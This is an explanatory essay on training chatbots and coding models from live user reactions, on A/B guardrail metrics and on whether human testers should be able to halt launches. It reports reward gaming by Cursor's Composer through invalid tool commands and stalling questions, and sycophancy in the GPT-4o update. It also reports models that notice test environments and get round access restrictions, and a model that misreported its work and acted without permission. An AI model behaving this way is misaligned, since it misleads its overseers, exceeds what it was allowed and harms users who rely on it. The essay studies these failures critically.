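Emojis were harder to control than the team expected. In one experiment, the engineers removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations. So a habit that one version picks up can grow in the next even if nothing rewards it.

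CharacterFlywheel lists well-being among the purposes of these conversations but reports no measure of it, nor of loneliness or dependence. Each version had to pass automated safety checks and a review in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Such checks can catch a clearly unacceptable reply, but not the gradual effect of many pleasant ones. The paper is therefore good evidence that repeated optimization can greatly raise engagement, but it doesn't show how this affected users.

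### Cursor trains on live reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut the time between versions from weeks to hours. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

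$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Training therefore favors showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. The business metric put strong pressure on the model, and this seems to have helped users.

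In March 2026, Cursor described doing the same for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's parameters. It then runs the new version on offline tests and releases it if nothing has become much worse. Cursor can do this as often as every five hours, which would allow the 1,752 decisions a year calculated earlier. But those decisions mainly catch broken versions, and almost all the pressure comes from the rewards, which Cursor extracts from billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each cycle.

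In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures, and faster answers may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily training on live reactions also worked on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where it raised the click-through rate for search suggestions in a ten-day A/B test.

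Cursor also found Composer gaming its rewards. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as its file reader. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers changed the reward.

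### Gaming that users wouldn't notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report. Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that work there.

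Cursor's two cases only partly support this argument. Users' reactions couldn't discourage the invalid commands while the company was discarding those examples. The engineers noticed the drop in editing through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints. A single clarifying question looks sensible to the person who receives it, and only someone who can see thousands of sessions would notice that the model asks too many.

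Users can expose gaming only if they notice the problem and react to it in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit hides an error instead of fixing it, or leaves a security hole, the program may run well for months, and the edit counts as a success because it stayed in the code. Messy code may cause no trouble until somebody else has to change it a year later. Users may also notice flattery and still reward it, as in the sycophancy experiments.

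A model can also raise its score by changing what people ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this could happen with an invented example of two models that write emails. Everyone starts with a routine request. The new model's routine emails are more often excellent, so its users trust it with something harder next time, while the old model's users mostly stick to routine requests.

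| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable replies to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Share of second requests that are difficult | 11% | 89% |
| Usable replies to second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

An A/B test that counted usable replies would favor the old model, although the new one is at least as good at both kinds of request. For the same reason, the test would favor a model that steered people toward easy requests, for example by ending each answer with an offer to do something simple. Its users would get good answers and have no reason to complain, even as they gave up on harder tasks the model might have helped with.

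Li recommends reporting success separately for each important kind of request. Cursor's published gain of 2.28% has no such breakdown, so part of it could reflect a change in what developers asked Composer to do. A breakdown would help rule this out if it separated easy requests from hard ones. Broad categories such as "writing emails" or "fixing bugs" would hide a shift from hard requests to easy ones.

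## Do guardrail metrics protect what nobody chose to measure?

Cursor's engineers caught Composer's drop in editing because they were monitoring how much it edited. Guardrail metrics add the same kind of monitoring to A/B tests and prevent some bad launches. It is less clear how well they protect against small harms, harms to a few people, and harms that no guardrail measures.

### Airbnb's three tests

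A change that improves one team's metrics can worsen another's. For example, a fraud team that adds an identity check might reduce fraud but also lose bookings, which it doesn't track. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a news report drawing on an account by the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes a system for catching such cases. If an experiment fails any of three tests, the affected teams review it before launch.

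The impact test fails if a metric falls by more than a threshold $t$. The power test fails if the standard error is too large compared with $t$, for instance more than 0.8$t$, which means the experiment needs more users or more time. The third test fails if the metric shows any statistically significant fall, however small. Airbnb can use it for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

If $t$ is 0.5% and the standard error is 0.4%, the most that this power test allows, the impact test works like this:

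| True effect on the metric | Chance that the impact test fails |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| −0.3% | 31% |
| −0.5% | 50% |
| −1.0% | 89% |

The guardrail test catches most large losses, but it also stops about one harmless change in nine. With ten unrelated metrics, about two thirds of harmless changes would fail at least one test. A company can reduce the false alarms by running larger experiments, but that slows everybody down, so it makes sense for a failed test to lead to a review rather than a ban.

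Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, of which reviewers stopped about 5 and let the other 20 or so go ahead. Some of those 20 were presumably false alarms, and in others the reviewers must have decided that the gain was worth the loss. The totals don't show how often they were right. Still, at that rate reviewers stopped about 60 experiments a year. Without the system, the teams responsible might have launched most of them unaware of the harm to other teams' metrics.

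Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* similarly treats a worse result on a guardrail as a decision for the team, because the loss may be expected and acceptable. But teams can't omit the guardrail. Spotify sets required guardrails for the whole home screen of its mobile app, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025. Microsoft likewise recommends computing a core set of metrics for every experiment in a product. Spotify reports that it rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect a problem, but the same page explains that this figure includes experiments that simply failed to improve their success metric, so guardrails alone account for less than 42%.

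### Twenty losses of 0.3%

Suppose that a guardrail test of the kind that Schultzberg and colleagues describe has a margin of 0.5%. A new version with a true loss of 0.3% will usually pass it in a large enough experiment, and correctly so. But if 20 launches in a row each cost 0.3%, the total loss is

$$1-0.997^{20}\approx 5.8\%,$$

more than eleven times the margin. Nobody broke the rule, because each test compared the new version only with the one before it.

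Spotify's additional veto on clear losses helps. Let $m$ be the margin and $s$ the standard error, and run both tests one-sided at the 5% level. A measured loss passes the guardrail test if it is below $m-1.645s$, and it avoids the veto if it is below $1.645s$. These two limits add up to $m$, so the smaller one cannot exceed $m/2$. With a margin of 0.5%, no version with a measured loss above 0.25% can pass both tests, whatever the size of the experiment. Smaller losses can still get through, and twenty true losses of 0.2% compound to 3.9%.

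Losses build up mainly when the changes that raise the success metric tend to harm the same thing, as when every new feature makes an app slightly slower.

Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. A trial may show that drug B is at most slightly worse than drug A, and a later trial may show that drug C is at most slightly worse than B. After enough rounds, doctors could be prescribing something no better than a placebo, even though every trial met its target. The usual remedy is to compare each new drug with the best established treatment, and to limit how much worse it may be so that it keeps a good part of that treatment's known advantage over a placebo.

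A software company could copy this by capping its total loss for the year. If it accepts a 1% loss over 20 launches, each launch gets a margin of about 0.05%. That is a tenth of the old margin, so each experiment needs about 100 times as many users, which few companies have.

A long-run holdout needs fewer users. The company keeps a random group of users on an old version for months while everybody else gets the new launches, and then compares the two. Facebook's group that gets none of its experiments serves this purpose. If a metric's standard deviation across users is twice its average, the company needs about seven million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one loss of 0.3%, but fewer than 20,000 to have the same chance of detecting the accumulated loss of 5.8%.

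The holdout measures the combined effect of the launches but not the effect of each one, so the company may have to reverse several changes to find the one that caused harm. Users in the holdout also go without a year of improvements. This matters little when the improvement is a new button, but a chatbot company can't ethically withhold a safety fix, and once it adds fixes to the old version, it no longer has a constant baseline. It also has to pay to keep the old model running.

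### A small group inside a large average

An average over all users can barely change even when a new model seriously harms a few of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 people. If a new model treated them so badly that they all left for good, the number of weekly users would fall by 0.07%, a seventh of the drop that a guardrail with a 0.5% margin allows. If the model instead encouraged their delusions and they talked to it more, the usage metrics would go up.

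Airbnb's rule for smaller experiments has a related weakness. An experiment that includes only some of the users has a larger standard error, and according to InfoQ, the threshold can be raised so that the experiment finishes in a similar time. With a quarter of the users, the standard error doubles, and the threshold would have to double too. This is reasonable if the company cares about its total, because a small group contributes little to it. But a change can then harm each person in that group twice as much before anyone reviews it.

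The company could check vulnerable groups separately. If 10 million people try each version, about 7,000 on each version would show those signs. That would give the company a good chance of noticing if some outcome, such as the share who mention seeing a doctor, rose or fell from 40% by a little over 2 percentage points. But the company has to identify these people first, which is intrusive, and OpenAI says that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. It should also identify them from what they wrote before the test, because otherwise the new model might change who shows the signs and make the comparison unfair. Checking many groups also brings more false alarms, so the company can't treat every subgroup result as a reason to stop.

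### Harms with no metric yet

Someone also has to think of the group and the harm, and even then it may take a long time to create a metric. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) points out that when OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, its own safety documentation warned that users might become emotionally dependent on the model. But OpenAI created its test sets for emotional reliance and mental health only with an update in October 2025, and then added both to its standard pre-release safety review. For more than a year after the warning, a model could therefore have made users more dependent without failing any of OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also had no standard test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update.

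Other harms are harder to foresee because the test results give no sign of them. Many possible models can fit the training data about equally well, and which one training finds can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the copies were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

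Anyone choosing between two of these copies by their standard scores would see a tie, even though one might perform noticeably better on bad images. Similarly, the two lending models were equally profitable but approved different shares of group B.

Later work found that ordinary test scores are often more informative than this suggests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models and found that those with better scores on the standard test also tended to do better on several kinds of unfamiliar images, though not on all. Teney and colleagues (2022) then found real data on which models with better standard scores sometimes did worse on unfamiliar cases. The 2021 result is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were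 equally good by the standard test. A company deciding which model to promote is often closer to the situation D'Amour and colleagues studied, because it has already discarded the clearly weaker candidates and the remaining ones have similar scores.

A guardrail can catch an unforeseen harm if its metric happens to be related to that harm. For example, a model that confuses people in a new way may lead to more calls to customer support. So it is worth including a few broad guardrails, such as complaints or uninstalls, along with the specific ones, although they won't catch a harm that people enjoy or don't notice.

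### A lower score, and a launch

In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing tests of how ChatGPT's models behave with users under 18. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the tests use difficult cases drawn from real conversations and apply stricter standards than the tests for adults, including on emotional reliance. Two months later, OpenAI replaced these models in ChatGPT with GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for those on the free and cheapest plans.

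The system card for the new models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again covers users under 18. This time several scores had fallen. 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the card, gives these figures for Luna, where higher is better:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 0.927 | 0.734 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.932 | 0.901 |
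| Gore, standard test | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| Sexual content, standard test | 0.971 | 0.899 |

If the score is the share of answers that stay within policy, as in OpenAI's other tests of this kind, the share that broke policy on emotional reliance rose from about 7% to about 27%. On the tests for users under 18, both new models also did significantly worse on sexual content and age-restricted material, and Luna did worse on gore.

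According to 量子位, OpenAI accepted this because the new models are more willing to answer factual questions about sensitive subjects, and because reviewers found most of the rule-breaking answers not very serious. For minors, an additional classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) blocks some of what the model writes. OpenAI also cautions that the test cases are deliberately hard and that some results leave out the protections around the model, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users will see such answers.

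These are fair points about gore or age-restricted goods, where a frank answer to a factual question can break a strict rule without doing much harm. They are less convincing for emotional reliance, which had the largest fall in the table, because a chatbot that tells a lonely 14-year-old how much it enjoys their talks isn't answering a factual question. A classifier can also probably recognize a violent passage more easily than it can detect that a chatbot has been a little too affectionate for three weeks.

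Live tests could help settle this. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable answers in its online experiments. It promised to investigate why the two disagreed. For October, 量子位 mentions the human review and the classifier but no live experiment.

Even in August, the live result was weaker than it may sound, because OpenAI didn't publish the size of the experiment or a margin of error. In Spotify's terms, the model had passed a deterioration test but not necessarily a guardrail test. If one answer in 100,000 were undesirable, OpenAI would need to check about 43 million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth increase in that rate. It has enough traffic to do that, so it could publish the margin of error.

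There is still a good argument for taking live results seriously. The card also reports that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In a test of whether models get around access restrictions, GPT-6 Sol did so in 28% of cases, often on the grounds that the environment was artificial. OpenAI accepts that this makes it harder to know how far such results reflect real behavior.

Luna's score on gore was already an exception in August, when its other scores on the standard tests were similar to those of the model it replaced, and it fell further in October. This looks like the start of the same creep as in the 20 small losses, and each card mainly compares new models with the previous ones. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its tests and graders change. It could avoid this problem by keeping one old model as a fixed reference and running every new version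 of the tests on it too.

The October launch was normal by Airbnb's standards. The tests flagged a problem, people reviewed it, and the launch went ahead. The new models were also better in other ways, and they made fewer factual errors by nearly every measure. But a metric protects people only if a bad enough result would stop the launch. OpenAI's explanation would be easier to judge if the company had said beforehand how low a score on emotional reliance would do that.

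### Looking for what is missing

A company can't add a guardrail for a harm it doesn't know about, but it can look for unknown harms. The most systematic way is to try the product in a wide range of situations and read its output. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media, did this as an outsider for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). It ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a teen mode on August 18, 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and it fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms.

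The most useful finding was that parents got no alerts about more than a dozen new accounts linked to theirs, even though testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on them. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Scoring single answers couldn't have revealed this, because nothing was wrong with any one answer. Counting the alerts sent couldn't have revealed it either, unless someone also knew how many there should have been.

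OpenAI disputes the testing method, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but it ran the first round in July and early August, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on August 6. The new model may have caused some of the apparent decline with the teen mode. The failures themselves don't depend on the before-and-after comparison, and someone choosing guardrails needs a list of failures. But the prompts came from adult testers following a plan, so the list can't show how often real teenagers run into them.

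Interviews with users can reveal problems that no tester thought to check for, but they work best when the problems are fairly common. If 5% of users have a problem and would mention it, interviewing 30 randomly chosen users gives a 79% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only 0.07% do, the chance is 2%, so the company would have to seek those people out. It would also have to talk to people who have stopped using the product and, for children, to parents and teachers, who may notice a dependence that the child doesn't.

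Complaints and incident reports can reveal rarer problems, because the people affected come forward themselves. Researchers on the rchatgpt-pulse project studied 137,154 Reddit posts about ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. Emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out, and the researchers believe their monitoring system could have detected this months before the public started discussing it. That would have been well before OpenAI had its test for emotional reliance. But the claim was made in hindsight, and a system that watches for many trends will also pick up some that come to nothing.

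The same study found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 and contrasted this with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%. The 30.5% figure doesn't show how common attachment is among users, because it is a share of complaints, and people attached to the old model had the most reason to complain about its replacement. It is good evidence that attachment mattered a great deal to some users, which is enough reason to start measuring it.

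Once a company has found a problem in this way, it can turn the reports into a permanent test. OpenAI already does this for factual errors. It keeps a set of conversations in which users pointed out errors by earlier models, gives the same questions to each new model and counts the errors. GPT-5.6 Luna made roughly 30% fewer than the model before it. The method works well for factual errors because users can recognize them and report them with a button. Flattery or dependence will often have to be reported by someone other than the user.

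## Should human judgment stop a model that won its test?

Hands-on testing and users' complaints can reveal a problem before anyone has a metric for it. If that happens just before a launch, the organization has to weigh the opinion of a few people against a favorable A/B test. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It followed the test result and launched the update, withdrew it days later, and then published a detailed account of the mistake.

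### How the update passed its reviews

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The April changes included better use of the chatbot's memory and of more recent data, and the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI believes that these changes looked good individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward rates a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while a measure of what pleases users rates the flattering answer three points higher. If one change makes pleasing users 10% of the total reward, the candid answer still wins by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so a team testing that change alone would find nothing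 wrong. If three such changes raise its share to 30%, the candid answer loses by 0.2 points, and training starts to favor flattery.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. To judge the model's personality, it relied on offline evaluations, the A/B test and hands-on checks by experienced staff, which it calls "vibe checks".

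The offline results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, though that test partly counted the same kind of clicks that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it that could have settled the question. Managers had to decide whether a few subjective objections justified holding back a model with good results, and they launched it.

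The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn model had flattered users and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

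### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account in the New York Times that November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023. The move was controversial among researchers who didn't see why usage mattered.

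Engineers built many candidates for the April update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested them on users. A version called HH won. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

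This doesn't quite match OpenAI's account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though both could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a manager can do little with a report that a model feels off, whereas if the report says the model flatters people and drags out conversations, a few people could have counted how often it did so in a day or two.

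Stopping HH would probably not have prevented most of the harm. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that CEO Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic, because going back further would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was in general use for only about four days, so other versions were probably involved in most of them. It would be useful to know whether the Model Behavior team had objected to GG. If it hadn't, the team missed a milder form of the problem a month before noticing it in HH.

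### What testers notice, and what they get wrong

The best reason to give testers a veto is that they can notice things nobody thought to measure. They can also see patterns across many responses that individual users may miss. Someone in an A/B test who hears that their business idea is brilliant may be pleased, but a tester who hears the same about twenty different ideas knows that the praise is worthless.

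*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, argues outright that testers should have a veto. If they collectively think something is off, the company should have to find out why and then convince them before it launches. The commentary also objects that a new test for sycophancy would catch only sycophancy, and the next failure may be different. Without a veto or something like it, a measured gain will usually outweigh a harm that nobody has measured. Facebook's interaction score similarly limited which fixes to the news feed the company would accept.

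OpenAI accepted much of this argument. It promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. Days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The later commitment went well beyond this first response, which was the experimenters' remedy of a better metric, by letting judgment sometimes overrule the metrics.

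The first argument against a veto is that experts are poor at predicting which changes will help, since most ideas that companies test fail. Testers who have spent a year with one version may also find any new style strange. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognizing mental health problems. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Their sense that something was off was as real as the testers', but the new model was safer. The testers were also not neutral judges of warmth, because the Model Behavior team had helped make ChatGPT less cautious and robotic and more like an empathetic friend.

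A vague objection is also impossible to refute. If "it feels off" is enough to stop a launch, someone can use it against a model they dislike because a rival team built it or because it would make their own job harder. The engineers can't fix a problem that nobody has described to them. And holding back a good model deprives users of more accurate answers or better help with their code.

These objections are much stronger against a permanent veto than against a power to delay. If testers can hold a launch for a week while somebody works out what they noticed, a mistaken objection only delays the model by a week. The HH episode supports giving testers at least this power, because OpenAI found the problem within two days of releasing the model, and its testers had already raised concerns that were roughly right.

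### New tests and new targets

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update that followed work with more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the desired behavior. With new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, OpenAI could by October measure concerns that had been a matter of judgment in April.

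Outsiders can check OpenAI's models but not how the company decides to launch them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written three months after the rollback, asked who had approved the April update and what score would have stopped it. It noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

OpenAI reorganized the team that had raised the alarm. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), the team's roughly 14 researchers would now report to the head of Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training. The testers would be working for the person whose models they criticize, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that bank supervisors expect for effective challenge. But they could also raise problems while the model was still in training, when changes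 are easier to make. The same disagreement came up in 2026, when OpenAI moved its safety staff into the research organization. According to The Next Web, the company reasoned that safety would be part of decisions from the start instead of a final checkpoint, while critics thought the team would lose some of its independence.

In September 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy Statsig, which makes software for running A/B tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO* gives a price of $1.1 billion, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says the software was already central to how OpenAI ships products, and that Statsig's founder would lead engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The purchase was a large investment in experiments, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had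 gone back on its promise, because the same kind of software can run guardrail tests and switch off a bad version quickly.

The pressure to grow is more concerning. In October 2025, the month of the mental health update, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he described the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever faced and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

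Altman followed in December with a "code red" memo, in which he gave ChatGPT priority over side projects and called for "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, explain that this meant relying more on the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. They also report, in a later passage quoted by the blogger ziyunli in a post with the same title, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

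None of this shows that OpenAI ignored a warning after April 2025. But a tester who objected to a popular model that winter would have been asking managers to give up part of a target the whole company knew about.

### Launches that OpenAI changed or stopped

Human judgment worked fairly well in a case described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and no evaluation had picked this up. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check, which showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

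That didn't seem alarming, so the habit continued until it became more obvious in a later version. OpenAI then found that a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, accounted for 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In training, the reward for sounding nerdy had favored answers with such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. It was easy to act on what people noticed in this case because the fix took a few lines of text and presumably drove no users away.

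OpenAI gave up much more in March 2026, when it shelved a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that its advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and one had warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The system for estimating users' ages also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that engineers had trouble keeping illegal scenarios out of the answers and that investors saw little profit in the idea. Because there were so many reasons to stop, it is hard to say how much the advisers' judgment counted.

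In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than before but worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

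In April 2025 OpenAI was using its deception tests mainly to track progress, so canceling a model partly for deception is a change, and it fits what OpenAI promised after the rollback. However, "regressed" suggests a comparison with an earlier model, perhaps on a scored test. If so, OpenAI stopped this launch because of a metric. None of the three cases clearly shows OpenAI holding back a model on qualitative grounds alone after it won its A/B test, which OpenAI had promised to do if necessary.

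### Why one correct warning proves little

The testers were right about HH, but people who object to nearly everything will also be right about the failures. Imagine two teams that each review 50 updates, of which 5 turn out to be harmful:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates it objects to | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Harmless updates it objects to | 5 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Share of its objections that are right | 44% | 10% |

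Team A's objections help identify harmful updates, but Team B's don't, because 10% of the updates it objects to are harmful, the same share as among all updates. Yet seeing a team object to one harmful update barely helps us tell which team it is. Team A had an 80% chance of objecting and Team B a 60% chance, so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that this is Team A at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

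A company doesn't need testers who are usually right. Let $L$ be the loss from launching a harmful update and $C$ the cost of holding back a harmless one. If $p$ is the chance that an update is harmful given that the testers object, the company should hold it back when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If a harmful launch is four times as bad as a needless delay, the company should heed a team's objections when more than 20% of them are right. It should therefore listen to Team A, even though more than half of that team's objections are mistaken, and ignore Team B. The company needs to know which kind of team it has before it can make this choice sensibly.

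The question can't be answered from the public record, which consists mostly of warnings that came before a scandal. Another such warning concerns a study of ChatGPT's effects on users' emotions, which OpenAI ran with researchers at MIT. The study included a month-long trial with 981 people and found the worst outcomes among those who used the chatbot most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea, then took it up months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

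This warning came with data and had little effect, so quantifying an objection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. But the case has the same flaw as HH as evidence of how reliable warnings are. Reporters looked for ignored warnings after people had been harmed, and they rarely write about testers who disliked an update that turned out fine.

### Keeping a record of objections

A company could find out how good its testers are by recording their opinions on every update, including the ones they like. Before anybody sees the A/B results, each tester would write down, without consulting the others, what seems wrong, if anything, and the probability that the update will prove harmful within three months. This would keep one confident colleague from persuading the others and prevent anyone from claiming afterwards to have known all along.

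The company could check whether testers merely dislike change by having them compare two versions without telling them which is new. In some comparisons, both versions would be the same model or differ only in some harmless point of style. If testers object in a third of those comparisons, the company would have reason to give less weight to an ordinary complaint about tone.

An objection would then pause the launch for a fixed time, say a week, while analysts try to turn it into something they can count. For HH, they could have taken conversations from the A/B test and asked reviewers to mark excessive praise, without telling them which version wrote each conversation. If the old version overpraised users in 10% of conversations and the new one in 14%, about 1,030 conversations from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the analysts find nothing in that time, a named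 executive could still approve or stop the launch, but would have to write down the reason.

Three months after each launch, a panel would use complaints, surveys and samples of conversations to judge whether the update had harmed users. The panel shouldn't know whether the testers had objected. It should judge every launch, because otherwise the company would never learn what its testers had missed.

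If the company stops an update, it doesn't find out whether the objection was right. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, and the remedy is similar. When objections are mild, the company could release a random sample of the disputed updates to a small group of volunteers. OpenAI said after the rollback that it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase, which would suit this purpose, although volunteers may be harder to fool than other users. When testers fear serious harm, the company shouldn't test their objection on people, so its record will contain the least evidence about the most important objections.

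The company should also take care how it rewards testers. If it counts only correct objections, they will object to everything, and if it penalizes false alarms heavily, they will keep quiet unless they're certain. A standard solution is to ask testers for the probability that an update is harmful and grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the update was harmful, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and testers get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a tester who believes there is a 30% chance of harm expects a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.30 by saying 0%, and 0.46 by saying 80%.

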